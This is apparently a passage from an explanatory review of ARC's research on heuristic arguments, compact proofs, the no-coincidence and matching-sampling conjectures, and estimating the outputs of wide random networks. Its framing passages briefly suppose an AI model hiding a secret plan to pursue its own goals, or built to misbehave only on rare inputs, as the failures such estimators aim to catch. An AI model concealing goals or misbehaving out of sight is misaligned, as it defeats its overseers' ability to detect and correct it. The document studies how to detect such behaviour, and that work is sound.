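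Another problem arises with the permanent of a matrix, a number computed by choosing one entry from each row and column, multiplying them, and adding up the products for every possible choice. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) has permanent 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. A quick estimate multiplies the row averages, 1.5 and 3.5, and doubles the result because there are two products to add, which gives 10.5. The same method gives 12 with the column averages and 12.5 with the average of the whole matrix. A natural way to combine these estimates is 10.5 × 12 ÷ 12.5 = 10.08, which is very close to the true value of 10.

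But this combination fails the test of zero average error. Regression passes, but it can estimate a negative permanent for a matrix with no negative entries, such as a 3 × 3 matrix with a single 1 and eight zeros, whose permanent is 0. The choice of distribution is also arbitrary, since a particular neural network does not come with a specified family of problems. The 2024 paper drops the test and acknowledges that it has no satisfactory replacement.

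ARC therefore has no general account of what makes a heuristic argument valid. In 2025 it reorganized its work around the matching sampling principle, which does not require such an account.

### What a proof costs

Proof has a standard of validity that heuristic arguments lack, so ARC needs a good reason to do without it. Some of the best evidence for such a reason comes from work that ARC supported. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove how accurate a very small transformer is. Transformers are the type of network behind large language models, but this one has only one layer and 8,320 weights. It receives four numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest. The researchers trained 151 copies from different random starting points, and the copies averaged 99.92% accuracy.

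The researchers first worked out how the models find the largest number in a list. Each model gives every number a weight that grows quickly with its size, so that 41 counts about 3.4 times as much as 40, and then copies the number with the most weight. The researchers used this understanding to design 102 ways of proving a lower bound on a model's accuracy. Each consists of a calculation on the model's parameters and a theorem that the result can never exceed the true accuracy. The length of a proof is roughly the amount of calculation it requires.

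| Kind of proof | Approximate operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million possible inputs | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Treat the model's three pathways separately | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use more of the explanation of how the model works | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify two of the pathways | 2 million | 61.0% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than running the model on every input, and it lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. But cutting the computation by another factor of 16 lowers the guarantee by 25 points. Without some of the researchers' cleverer bounding techniques, versions of the shortest proofs guarantee an accuracy of only about 0.0003%, which is too low to be useful. The models are equally accurate throughout, so all of the loss comes from the proofs.

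It happens because the explanation of the model is incomplete. Besides the pattern the researchers understood, the weights contain many small irregularities that look like noise. A proof has to allow for the worst way these could combine. Suppose a calculation contains 10,000 errors, each +0.001 or −0.001. If they are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.1. If they all have the same sign, the total is 10 in size. A proof must allow for 10 unless it can rule that out, which may mean checking the errors one by one. Gross and colleagues identify this buildup of structureless errors as a key obstacle to short proofs.

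The strictness is useful for judging explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading any account of how a network works, since a more faithful account gives a tighter bound and a simpler one gives a shorter proof. The numbers are discouraging for safety, however. Even the 95.31% bound would allow a model that picks the largest of four numbers to fail on nearly one input in twenty.

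The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes ARC's research as an attempt to combine interpretability with formal verification. ARC would still require explanations that a computer can process, but would not require certainty. In the example with 10,000 errors, a heuristic estimator would treat the errors as unrelated and estimate their total at around 0.1, until it was given an argument showing a pattern among them.

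### When the estimate is wrong

That presumption could fail in the cases that matter most for safety. In the earlier example of a catastrophe that requires three conditions, the estimator would return a probability of 10⁻³⁰ even if one hidden cause could produce all three, unless it was given an argument that accounted for that cause.

The 2022 paper gives a physical example of this problem. Fifteen balls start at random places on the left half of a frictionless pool table, moving in random directions. An estimator that treats the balls as independent predicts that they will soon be spread evenly over the table, and after 20 seconds this is almost exactly right. But there is a tiny chance that all the balls start out moving almost straight up and down in separate lanes, so that they never collide and stay on the left for a long time. After a long enough time, this possibility accounts for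 most of the balls' remaining tendency to be on the left, and the estimator leaves it out.

Heuristic arguments have also failed in number theory, where they usually do well. Fermat's last theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The simplest heuristic argument gives a 2.8% chance of any solution for n = 4 and 0.14% for n = 5, and checking small cases quickly lowers these. But for n = 3, it gives a 100% chance. It also implies that a search up to a million should find about three solutions, but the search finds none. Under the heuristic, the probability of finding none is about 5%, which is suspicious but not conclusive. The explanation is a formula that turns any solution into a larger one. Every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all.

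ARC replies that when an estimate is wrong, some structure should explain the error, and an argument that points out this structure will correct the estimate. This was true of the cubes and the pool balls. ARC's hope that it holds much more widely draws on Timothy Gowers's no-coincidence principle, the idea that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. In an online discussion of the principle, Hilton stresses that the explanation need not be a proof. He mentions the mathematician John Conway's word "probvious" for statements that have a convincing heuristic argument.

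Some evidence for this comes from mathematics. Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find convincing heuristic arguments for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously because they were judging their own arguments. The estimate also measures how often such arguments exist, not how often they are right.

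They also point out that insisting on proof would rule out most useful predictions. A proof that a large enough collection of colliding particles spreads out evenly might have to show that nothing like life arises in it and rearranges the particles. Almost everyone would still be willing to predict how a gas spreads without such a proof.

The reply gives good reason to think a correction exists, but a developer also has to find it in time. In 1853 the mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 slightly more often than a remainder of 1. There is a good heuristic explanation, but Christiano and colleagues believe mathematicians took many decades to recognize it. Chebyshev could at least see the bias in his counts of primes, whereas a developer facing a failure too rare to appear in any sample would have no such evidence that the estimate is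 missing an argument.

An estimate can also be badly wrong when every argument behind it is correct, if someone has selected only the arguments that push it down. Letting two sides debate doesn't always help. The 2022 paper constructs an infinite sum with a finite value in which two-thirds of the terms are negative, but each positive term has twice the weight of a negative one. Two debaters who take turns revealing the terms that favor them push the estimate toward infinity, because the one arguing for a large value gains more with each turn. Christiano and colleagues think such problems affect only badly behaved quantities. They write that finding them in ordinary quantities too would call the whole project into question.

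One partial defense is surprise accounting, which penalizes an explanation for its length and for whatever it leaves unexplained. It favors a short argument that accounts for a pattern over a long list of convenient calculations. But a critic in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* doubts that a search for explanations would focus on the right details. Training puts a network's limited capacity into whatever improves its performance, but a model's secret plan to pursue its own goals might not affect performance. The critic could not see how to build a search that would reliably explain such a plan without also working on countless details that don't matter.

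## The conjectures the programme rests on

ARC's defense of heuristic arguments assumes that every badly wrong estimate has an explanation. If some networks behaved in surprising ways for no reason, there would be no missing argument to find and no way to correct the estimate. ARC has tried to make this assumption precise enough to test. Its computational no-coincidence conjecture concerns whether surprising behavior always has an explanation short enough to write down. Its stronger matching sampling principle is that a computer given a suitable explanation can estimate a network's average output at least as well as it could by running the network.

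### Gowers's principle

Mathematicians are confident of many things they can't prove. Nobody has proved that each digit from 0 to 9 makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, but hardly anyone doubts it. Gowers explains this confidence with the principle that an "apparently outrageous coincidence" in mathematics must have a reason. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the expansion, a mathematician should be able to explain the excess. There is no sign of an explanation, so mathematicians expect the digits to appear equally often.

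A principle this loose is hard to argue about. ARC found that some researchers shared the intuition and others didn't, and it wanted a statement that could turn out to be false. Eric Neyman proposes one about logic circuits in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025).

### A version for circuits

The circuits take a string of 3n zeros and ones and output another string of the same length. They are reversible, meaning every gate can run backwards, so different inputs always give different outputs. A circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros.

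When n = 20, the strings have 60 bits, and about a trillion inputs (2⁴⁰) end in 20 zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs thoroughly, each of these has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of producing an output that ends in 20 zeros, so the expected number of such outputs is about a million. The chance of getting none is then about e^(−1,000,000), or e^(−2ⁿ) in general, so a circuit with property P looks like an outrageous coincidence.

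The conjecture is that there exists a checking program V, which receives a circuit C and a string of advice π and either accepts or rejects. V must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. It must also meet two conditions:

- For every circuit C that has property P, there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept.
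- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

Neyman suggests building a random circuit from n² layers of n gates each, with random wiring. Each gate applies one of the 40,320 reversible functions on three bits, chosen at random. For n = 20, there are fewer than 2^240,000 such circuits, and each has a chance of only about 2^(−1,500,000) of having property P by luck, so luck alone should not produce a single example.

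Some circuits do have property P. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the 20 zeros at the end of an input into 20 ones, so it has the property for an obvious reason that a short piece of advice could point out. In effect, the conjecture is that every circuit with property P has some such reason, and that a single formal language can express all of these reasons.

### Why the checker may make mistakes

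The conjecture would be much harder to believe if V had to reject every circuit that lacks property P. Any ordinary logic circuit can be turned into a reversible circuit that leaves the last n bits alone when the logic circuit outputs 1 and flips them when it outputs 0. The reversible circuit has property P exactly when the logic circuit never outputs 1. If V made no mistakes, it could therefore use a short piece of advice to confirm that a logic circuit never outputs 1, whenever that is true. That would prove NP = coNP. Most complexity theorists believe this equality is false, and ARC doesn't believe it either.

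Under the 99% condition, V only has to detect that a circuit is unusual in a way that could plausibly give it property P. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits untouched and thoroughly scrambles the other 2n. The first n bits no longer affect whether the output ends in zeros, so there are only 2ⁿ separate chances of a match, each with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The chance of no match rises to about 1/e, or 37%. V has to accept every circuit of this kind that has property P, and it may be unable to tell them apart from the other 63%. It can accept all circuits of this kind, because they are a tiny fraction of random circuits.

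### Attempts to test the conjecture

ARC's first attempt at a formal statement used circuits that output 1 on every input. This didn't work, because many natural kinds of random circuit almost always have a constant output, so there is no coincidence to explain. A checker could also, without any advice, run the circuit on a few inputs and accept if every output was 1. Property P avoids this shortcut because a checker would need about 2ⁿ runs to find a violation. The choice of gates also matters. A circuit built only from Toffoli gates, which flip one bit when two others are both 1, always maps a string of zeros to itself, so it can never have property P and the conjecture would be trivially true.

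ARC has also examined small reversible circuits that have property P. Neyman reports that in every case the reason was immediately clear from looking at the circuit. This is mildly encouraging, but a small circuit limits how complicated the reason can be, and the conjecture might fail only for large circuits.

To refute the conjecture, someone would have to show that every efficient checker either misses a circuit that has property P or accepts too many random ones. Neyman says a refutation might show that each checker misses some circuit without identifying the circuit. Identifying it could defeat the refutation, because a proof that the circuit has property P could itself serve as the advice. The conjecture would also become pointless if property P turned out to be common among random circuits. Hilton thinks this is very unlikely but says ARC would then have to abandon the conjecture.

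The conjecture may be impossible to prove. ARC suspects that the standard axioms of mathematics can't settle it, because they probably can't rule out that some circuit has property P by chance. Researchers could still find a particular checker that seems to work.

Others have worked on the conjecture. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows that a slightly weakened version, together with a plausible extra assumption, implies arbitrarily stronger versions. In *refuting NCP*, a set of personal notes, the writer expects the principle to hold for many roughly compressible systems "for dumb reasons" but not in general.

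*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) begins to extend the conjecture from circuits to neural networks. Dunbar and Aaronson needed networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, because otherwise a seemingly rare property might not be rare. Many ordinary networks fail this requirement. If the fixed function in each layer replaces negative numbers with zero, two unrelated inputs have a correlation of about 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and the correlation approaches 1 as layers are added. Dunbar and Aaronson prove that, in very wide networks with suitably scaled random weights, the correlation shrinks toward zero exactly when the fixed function is nonlinear and averages zero on Gaussian inputs. Subtracting 1/√(2π), about 0.4, from the function above satisfies both conditions.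 For such networks, they propose replacing property P with the property that no input in a given set produces an output whose entries are all negative.

Their result supplies a setting for the conjecture but doesn't test it. They argue that if the conjecture is true, that would be evidence that rare behavior leaves detectable structure. If it is false, that would suggest that inscrutable circuits are common and probably occur inside AI models. ARC makes a similar argument about trained networks. Their loss is far lower than that of random networks, which is a very surprising property for a set of weights, and ARC expects an explanation for the same reason it expects one for property P. *A computational no-coincidence principle* dates the conjecture to 2023 and describes it as at least partly "load-bearing" for the agenda, although ARC had not worked on it directly for a while. ARC might change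 direction if the conjecture proved false.

### Matching the accuracy of sampling

The no-coincidence conjecture concerns a checker that only accepts or rejects, but the Alignment Research Center (ARC) needs a numerical estimate for its plan. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets a standard for how good that estimate should be.

Let M be a network design and θ its weights. The network receives two inputs, a context c and a random input x, and the task is to estimate its average output over x for a given c. The estimator G receives the weights, some advice π about their structure, the context, and a tolerance ε. The matching sampling principle is that for every design there is an estimator, and for every choice of weights there is advice no longer than a fixed multiple of the weights, such that G meets three requirements:

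- It takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network 1/ε² times.
- It is mechanistic, so it deduces its estimate from the network's structure.
- Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, satisfies

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x M_θ(c, x)].

E stands for an average and Var for a variance. The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging N = 1/ε² independent runs, which equals the variance divided by N. If a network outputs 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, its variance is 1/4. With ε = 0.01, a tester runs it 10,000 times and is typically off by 0.005. The estimator has to do at least as well on average with about the same amount of computation.

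The context prevents the advice π from simply containing the correct average for G to copy out, which was possible in an earlier version without a context. If c is a string of 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ possible contexts, too many for the advice to hold a separate answer to each, so it has to contain something generally useful about the network. ARC asks only for accuracy on average over contexts, because a context could itself encode a program, and no fixed advice could explain every possible program.

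Sampling is a demanding benchmark because it works on any network, however strange, and its error doesn't depend on how complicated the network is.

### An easy case

Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. A simple heuristic argument puts its average output at 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. A tester would need about 10,000 runs to notice the difference. If only the first 10 bits affect the output, though, there are just 1,024 cases to consider, and the circuit outputs 1 for 502 of them.

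The advice in this example is that the other 90 bits don't matter. It doesn't include the number 502, which is an accident with no deeper explanation. The estimator finds that number by checking all 1,024 cases. If it has time for only some of them, it counts each unchecked case as 0.5. When the 1,024 outputs are like the results of independent coin flips, the typical errors are as follows:

| Runs allowed | Sampling | Deductive estimate |
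|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.015 |
| 512 | 0.022 | 0.011 |
| 1,024 | 0.016 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0 |

At 512 runs, the deductive estimate is better by only a factor of two, because much of what remains is patternless and the estimator has to check it case by case. ARC therefore aims only to match sampling in general, but expects to do much better when there is more structure. For example, if a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, measuring the conditions separately takes about three million runs, while observing all three at once would take about 10¹⁸.

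Advice can also correct a false assumption of independence. For example, suppose a circuit outputs 1 only when x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and x₂ and x₃ are both 1. Treating the two pairs as independent gives an average output of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. But both pairs contain x₂, so the circuit outputs 1 whenever all three bits are 1, and the average is 1/8. An estimator given advice that the pairs share x₂ gets the correct average without running the circuit.

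### Winer's current version

In his June 2026 post for the Alignment Research Center, Winer starts from an average-case form of the principle. For any network design and any degree of precision, some mechanistic estimator should do at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that design. This form includes no advice because random weights have no special structure to point out.

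He illustrates "mechanistic" with prime factors. Each whole number up to 2³⁰, about a billion, has the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the problem is to estimate the average value. Suppose a check of 10,000 numbers finds 5,100 values of +1 and 4,900 of −1. The sampling estimate is the surplus of 200 divided by 10,000, or 0.02. The mechanistic estimate assumes that the unchecked values are unrelated to the checked ones and cancel out, so it is 200 divided by 2³⁰, or about 0.0000002. If the values cancel as well as independent coin flips do, the true average is typically within about 0.00003 of zero, and the mechanistic estimate is far more accurate.

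That estimate relies on an assumption. Winer noted in June that the assumption was unproved but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. His position did not depend on the hypothesis, because he argued that if the assumption were false, there would be a heuristic argument for why, and the estimator could take that argument as advice.

He also points out that the estimator may choose at random which numbers to check. The principle forbids only the assumption that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones.

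*Mechanistic Probability Estimation* lists three settings that ARC wants to handle: random networks without advice, the worst possible weights with the best possible advice, and trained networks with advice learned during training. Winer hopes to reduce the harder settings to the random one. Any string of a million coin flips is almost impossible to compress, but the only important fact about it is that it is random, which takes one sentence to state. In computer science, a string's "sophistication" is the length of the shortest program that describes a family in which the string is typical. If advice described such a family for trained weights, the estimator could treat the weights as a random draw from that more complicated family.

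*Competing with sampling* outlines a related approach. Researchers would first build an estimator that works on every program that can't be quickly reconstructed from a much shorter description. If a program does have such a description, the estimator would receive it as advice and analyze it instead of the program. This would work only if every structure that misleads an estimator also makes the program compressible, which no one has proved.

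### The link to derandomization

Sampling uses random choices, so the principle is related to an old question in computer science, whether randomness ever gives algorithms a real advantage. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a deterministic algorithm can solve in polynomial time. BPP is the corresponding class for algorithms that may make random choices and occasional errors. Chen and Tell's *New ways of studying the BPP = P conjecture* (2023) surveys attempts to show that the two classes are the same, which would mean that any efficient randomized algorithm has an efficient deterministic replacement.

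A standard way to build the replacement is to stretch a short random seed into a long string that the algorithm can't distinguish from truly random bits. The deterministic version tries every seed and takes the majority answer. This can greatly increase the running time, which BPP = P allows but the matching sampling principle does not. A closer parallel to the principle is "free lunch" derandomization, which removes randomness with essentially no extra time and makes errors only on inputs that are infeasible to find. Ball, Chen and Tell work toward such algorithms in *Towards Free Lunch Derandomization from Necessary Assumptions (and OWFs)*.

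Even complete success there wouldn't give ARC what it wants. An algorithm that runs a network on cleverly chosen pseudorandom inputs still assumes those inputs are representative. It might match the accuracy of sampling without explaining why the network behaves as it does, and it could miss a network built to misbehave on other inputs.

A reader similarly argued in the discussion of *ARC progress update* that the benefit comes from using structure, whether or not the method involves sampling. More sophisticated sampling methods already use structure. Importance sampling, for instance, draws more inputs from the regions that matter most and then adjusts their weight in the average.

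ARC replied that a mechanistic estimator should beat these methods too, and that its own principle almost implies this. One can treat any sophisticated sampler as the network M and its coin flips as the input x. With ε = 1, the principle then implies that some mechanistic estimator takes about as long as one run of the sampler and has no greater squared error. The argument has a technical gap because the principle allows a different estimator for each design. Wu and colleagues nonetheless conjecture that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure if it has access to the network's training history, a claim they acknowledge is bold. It would mean, for example, that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without having them play.

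### Reasons to believe them

Much of ARC's confidence comes from experience in mathematics and physics. A researcher might expect a search algorithm to succeed 1% of the time and find that it succeeds 99% of the time. Christiano argues that in essentially every case like this, people have eventually understood the system well enough for their calculations to agree roughly with the experiment. He thinks it very likely that neural networks also have good explanations, but he sees a less than even chance that finding them is not much harder than training the network.

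This record is less conclusive than it sounds, because mathematicians and physicists tend to study questions that seem interesting and likely to have an answer, and trained networks are not selected that way.

The average-case form has more direct evidence. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes deductive methods that roughly match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors, on several random problems, such as counting the solutions of a random logic formula. ARC's methods were further behind sampling on one type of random permanent. Matching sampling is trivial for another type, in which each matrix entry is randomly +1 or −1. The products that make up the permanent are uncorrelated, so an estimator can compute as many as it has time for and count the rest as zero. ARC's later results on wide random networks are stronger evidence, but those networks need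 no advice either.

The principle is a much stronger claim when M is a general-purpose computer and the context is a random program, stopped after a million steps. Every program has some fixed chance of being drawn, so if the estimator stayed wrong about even one, its average error would eventually exceed the shrinking error limit. The estimator would therefore have to converge to the right answer for every program, without advice, and would probably need to search for explanations on its own.

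### Behavior without a short explanation

Critics object that most true statements about computations are arbitrary. For example, a simple program may stop after exactly 100 steps, and there may be no better explanation for this than running it and seeing it stop.

Hilton agrees that such facts need no reason. Ten bits are enough to specify one of 1,024 possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance of showing some odd behavior, about ten will show it by luck. The principle applies only when a coincidence is too unlikely to have arisen by chance, even after allowing for all the possibilities someone could have picked. Property P meets this test by a huge margin. Ordinary accidents therefore don't count against the principle, but this also limits what ARC can promise. A network with a trillion weights has an enormous number of possible accidents, and some harmful behavior could be one of them.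 The estimator would then have to find it by checking cases, as it did with the 1,024 inputs.

### Structure hidden by cryptography

Winer gives cryptographic scrambling as the reason for watching the training. Scrambling could also hide why a circuit has property P. This wouldn't refute the no-coincidence conjecture, which requires only that good advice exist. The advice could consist of the original circuit, the reason it has property P, and the random choices used in the scrambling. The checker would repeat the scrambling and confirm that the result matches the scrambled circuit.

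ARC's "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle addresses how to find the advice when it isn't provided. ARC conjectures that for every training algorithm that turns a random seed into weights, there is an explaining algorithm that turns the same seed into advice, in at most a constant multiple of the training time. This corresponds to Winer's plan to record structure during training. If explaining took as long as training, the total time would double, which ARC calls "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe."

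The estimator generally can't verify this advice. Suppose a training algorithm tries a huge number of random weight settings and keeps the one whose average output is most extreme. The explaining algorithm has access to the search and can report that the weights were selected this way, but the finished weights contain no short proof of it. ARC accepts that the estimator must use the report without verifying it, because the principle guarantees accuracy on average over training runs. The guarantee therefore depends on a reliable explaining algorithm, and so far ARC has only partial results for trained networks.

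### Facts learned from the world

Many of the facts encoded in a language model don't follow from mathematics. For example, "Barack" is usually followed by "Obama," and no analysis of a network's structure could show that this is true of the world. An explanation of the model's low loss would have to include many such facts, so it might seem far too large to find.

ARC expects the explanation to learn such facts from the data, just as the model does. A commenter on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* supports this by comparing training to a process that weighs possible models against the evidence. The commenter argues that a network with too few weights to memorize separately that apples fall, that pears fall and so on still learns when to replace these facts with a theory, so a search for explanations might too. Winer says people sometimes ask whether ARC is really training a second model that it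 knows to be honest, which he calls "very loosely correct."

A mechanistic analysis of a model can also use data about the world. Suppose the inputs come from a Gaussian with variance 1 and an unknown mean, and the model outputs the square of its input. Given T sample inputs, a tester could estimate the average output by squaring each sample and averaging the results. Or the tester could use the samples only to estimate the mean, then calculate the average output as 1 plus the mean squared. If the true mean is 1 and T is large, the expected squared error is about 6/T for the direct average and 4/T for the calculation. The calculation is more accurate because it uses what the tester already knows about the shape of the distribution. Nobody has nearly as simple a description of the inputs people actually give to a language model, and Winer thinks ARC would need at least some prior assumptions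 about them.

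## Predicting the average output of wide random networks

In May 2026, Wu and colleagues at ARC published an algorithm that meets, and often beats, the standard of the matching sampling principle for MLPs with random weights and random inputs. If a network is wide enough, meaning it has enough neurons in each layer, the algorithm predicts its average output more accurately than sampling does with the same amount of computation.

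### The problem

The network has L hidden layers of n neurons each. It takes n numbers as input and returns n numbers as output. Each hidden layer uses the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, which researchers call ReLU, and the output layer only multiplies by its weights. With two hidden layers, the network computes

M(x) = W₃ φ(W₂ φ(W₁x)),

where φ is ReLU. Every weight comes independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, which is a common starting point for training. Every input number comes from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The algorithm receives the weights and has to estimate the average of each output over all possible inputs.

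The average would be zero if it were also taken over all random networks, because each weight in the output layer is equally likely to be positive or negative. For a particular network, each average output is typically around 1 in size, and its sign depends on the specific weights.

Wu and colleagues measure accuracy by the mean squared error, averaged over random networks, and computation by the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are individual additions and multiplications. Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to reach an error of ε², and each run takes about n² operations per layer, so for a fixed depth the total number of FLOPs is proportional to n²/ε².

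### One neuron

A neuron in the first hidden layer adds up n Gaussian numbers, each multiplied by a fixed weight. Its sum z is therefore exactly Gaussian, with mean 0 and a standard deviation s that follows from the weights. Half the time z is negative and the neuron passes on 0. The other half of the time it passes on z, which then averages s√(2/π), or about 0.80s. The neuron's average activation is half of this:

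s/√(2π) ≈ 0.40s.

A tester who didn't know the formula would need about 21,000 random inputs to get within 1% of this number, give or take.

In later layers, the sum usually has a mean m other than 0. The average activation is then

m·Φ(m/s) + s·p(m/s),

where p is the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. If m = 0.8 and s = 1.17, for example, the average is 0.97. Applying ReLU to the mean alone would give 0.8, which is too low because ReLU removes the negative values that had been pulling the average down.

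The problem would be easy if every neuron's sum were Gaussian and the algorithm knew its mean and standard deviation. Past the first layer, the sums are only approximately Gaussian. Each neuron there adds up many small, nearly unrelated contributions, and by the central limit theorem their total is close to Gaussian even if the individual contributions are not.

### From one layer to the next

In a network with 256 neurons per layer, each sum in the first layer has a variance of about 2. After ReLU, each activation has a mean of about 0.56 and a variance of about 0.68.

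Neurons in the same layer receive the same inputs, and their random weights overlap a little by chance, so two neurons' sums have a covariance of around 0.125, positive or negative. ReLU reduces this to about a quarter of its size, or 0.03. That is small compared with a variance of 0.68, but a neuron in the next layer receives more than 32,000 such pairs, and together they typically change the variance of its sum by about 6%.

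The algorithm therefore has a version, covariance propagation, that carries all the means and covariances forward:

1. Start with the input distribution. Every mean is 0, every variance is 1 and every covariance between different inputs is 0.
2. Multiply by the weights. If the activations have means μ and covariance matrix Σ, the next layer's sums have means Wμ and covariance matrix WΣWᵀ. This step introduces no new error.
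3. Treat each sum as Gaussian, and calculate its mean and variance after ReLU with formulas like the ones above.
4. Multiply the covariance of each pair of neurons by the probability that one is active and by the probability that the other is.
5. Repeat for each hidden layer, multiply by the output layer's weights and return the means.

With one hidden layer, this gives the exact answer. With more, the errors come from steps 3 and 4.

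### What the Hermite polynomials do

Step 4 is the beginning of a longer formula. To derive it, Wu and colleagues write ReLU as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which begin 1, z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. When z is a standard Gaussian, these polynomials are uncorrelated with each other, so each one captures something that the earlier ones miss. The sum for ReLU begins

max(0, z) = 0.40 + 0.50z + 0.20(z² − 1) + …

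If two neurons have jointly Gaussian sums with covariance C, their covariance after ReLU is

a₁a₂C + ½b₁b₂C² + …,

where a and b are coefficients that come from the z and z² − 1 terms for each neuron. For ReLU, a is the probability that the neuron is active. In the 256-neuron example, a is 0.5, b is about 0.28 and C is typically 0.125. The first term is then 0.031 and the next is 0.0006, or 2% of it. Making the network four times as wide halves C, so the second term falls to 1% of the first. Step 4 keeps only the first term, which is a good approximation in a wide network.

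The same shortcut fails for a neuron's variance (its covariance with itself), because the variance stays near 2 however wide the network is. The first term alone would give a variance of 0.5 after ReLU, but the correct value is 0.68, so step 3 calculates variances separately. At higher orders, the algorithm handles repeated neurons by also expanding powers of ReLU, such as its square, in Hermite polynomials.

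An ordinary Taylor series would work badly here. ReLU has a kink at zero, so it has no Taylor series there. Even for a smooth function, infinitely many terms would not shrink as the network got wider, so cutting the series off anywhere would leave an error that width couldn't reduce. A Hermite coefficient adds up all the terms that involve only a neuron's own mean and variance, and the remaining terms shrink with width.

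### Why the dropped terms are small

Covariance propagation treats the sums in a layer as jointly Gaussian, so it sets all their cumulants above second order, including skewness, to zero. In a wide random network, the covariance between two different neurons is about 1/√n in size. A third-order cumulant of three different neurons is about 1/n, and each further order is smaller by another factor of √n.

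The general algorithm tracks cumulants up to a chosen maximum order K and drops the rest, which gives a mean squared error of about 1/nᴷ. A fourth-order cumulant that involves two neurons twice each is about 1/n in size, much larger than one involving four different neurons. When the algorithm stops at third order, it also keeps one extra number, the total of these larger cumulants, because dropping them would cause most of its error. The total is enough because the next layer's random weights mix the neurons so thoroughly that the individual values matter much less.

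Wu and colleagues tested a version without this extra number and without the separate treatment of repeated neurons, and its error no longer fell as width increased. Others had already carried means and covariances through neural networks. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, its researchers found these two additions only because their goal was to beat sampling.

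Physicists use similar reasoning to decide which terms they can neglect. Winer and Hanin's *Deep Neural Nets as Hamiltonians* (2025) treats a random network as a physical system in which the input is the arrangement of the parts and the output is the energy. To find how many inputs have a given energy, Winer and Hanin need averages of long products of random weights. A rule named after the physicist Gian-Carlo Wick turns each average into a sum over all the ways to pair the factors. For example, the average of z⁴ for a standard Gaussian z is 3, because there are three ways to split four copies of z into pairs.

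Each pairing contributes some power of the network's width, so a few pairings account for almost the whole answer when the network is wide. One of Winer and Hanin's calculations, with two weight matrices, has nine pairings, only three of which matter at leading order. Their results describe a typical wide network, whereas ARC's algorithm uses the weights of a particular network as input. But the algorithm's formula for passing cumulants through ReLU is also a sum over diagrams of possible connections, and Wu and colleagues adapted these diagrams from statistical physics.

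### The theorem

Higher orders are more accurate but cost more. There are about nᴷ cumulants of order K, which is 16.8 million when n = 256 and K = 3, and multiplying them by the weights takes about nᴷ⁺¹ operations. From third order on, the algorithm can store the cumulants in a factorized form, as smaller tables from which it could rebuild the full one. This reduces the cost by a factor of n without changing the estimate. For a fixed depth, and leaving out constant factors, the costs compare as follows:

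| Highest order tracked | Mean squared error | Basic algorithm | Factorized algorithm | Sampling to the same error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/n | n² | n² | n³ |
| 2 | 1/n² | n³ | n³ | n⁴ |
| 3 | 1/n³ | n⁴ | n³ | n⁵ |
| 4 | 1/n⁴ | n⁵ | n⁴ | n⁶ |

For a network with 1,000 neurons per layer, covariance propagation reaches an error of about one in a million with about a billion operations per layer. To match that, sampling would need a million runs of a million operations per layer, or a trillion operations per layer in total.

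The theorem's guarantee is slightly weaker than the table's figures because it covers every error target, including those between two rows. A target slightly below 1/n² requires third-order cumulants, so the basic algorithm takes time proportional to n⁴, the same as sampling. The factorized algorithm still takes time proportional to only n³. Wu and colleagues therefore prove that the basic algorithm is as fast as sampling up to a constant factor, and that the factorized one reaches an error of ε² in time proportional to n/ε², a factor of n faster than sampling, as long as ε² is no larger than about 1/n².

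The proof has two main limits. It covers only polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, although Wu and colleagues believe that more work would extend it. It also keeps the depth L fixed while the width n grows. They conjecture that the error of the Kth-order method, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ. Doubling the depth would then multiply the error of the third-order method by up to eight. By contrast, averaging N sampled runs gives a relative error of 1/N at any depth.

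### Measured performance

A theorem about networks of unlimited width doesn't guarantee anything at a particular width, so Wu and colleagues also ran experiments. They used widths from 4 to 256, depths from 2 to 12 hidden layers, and maximum orders from 1 to 4. To find the true averages, they ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs.

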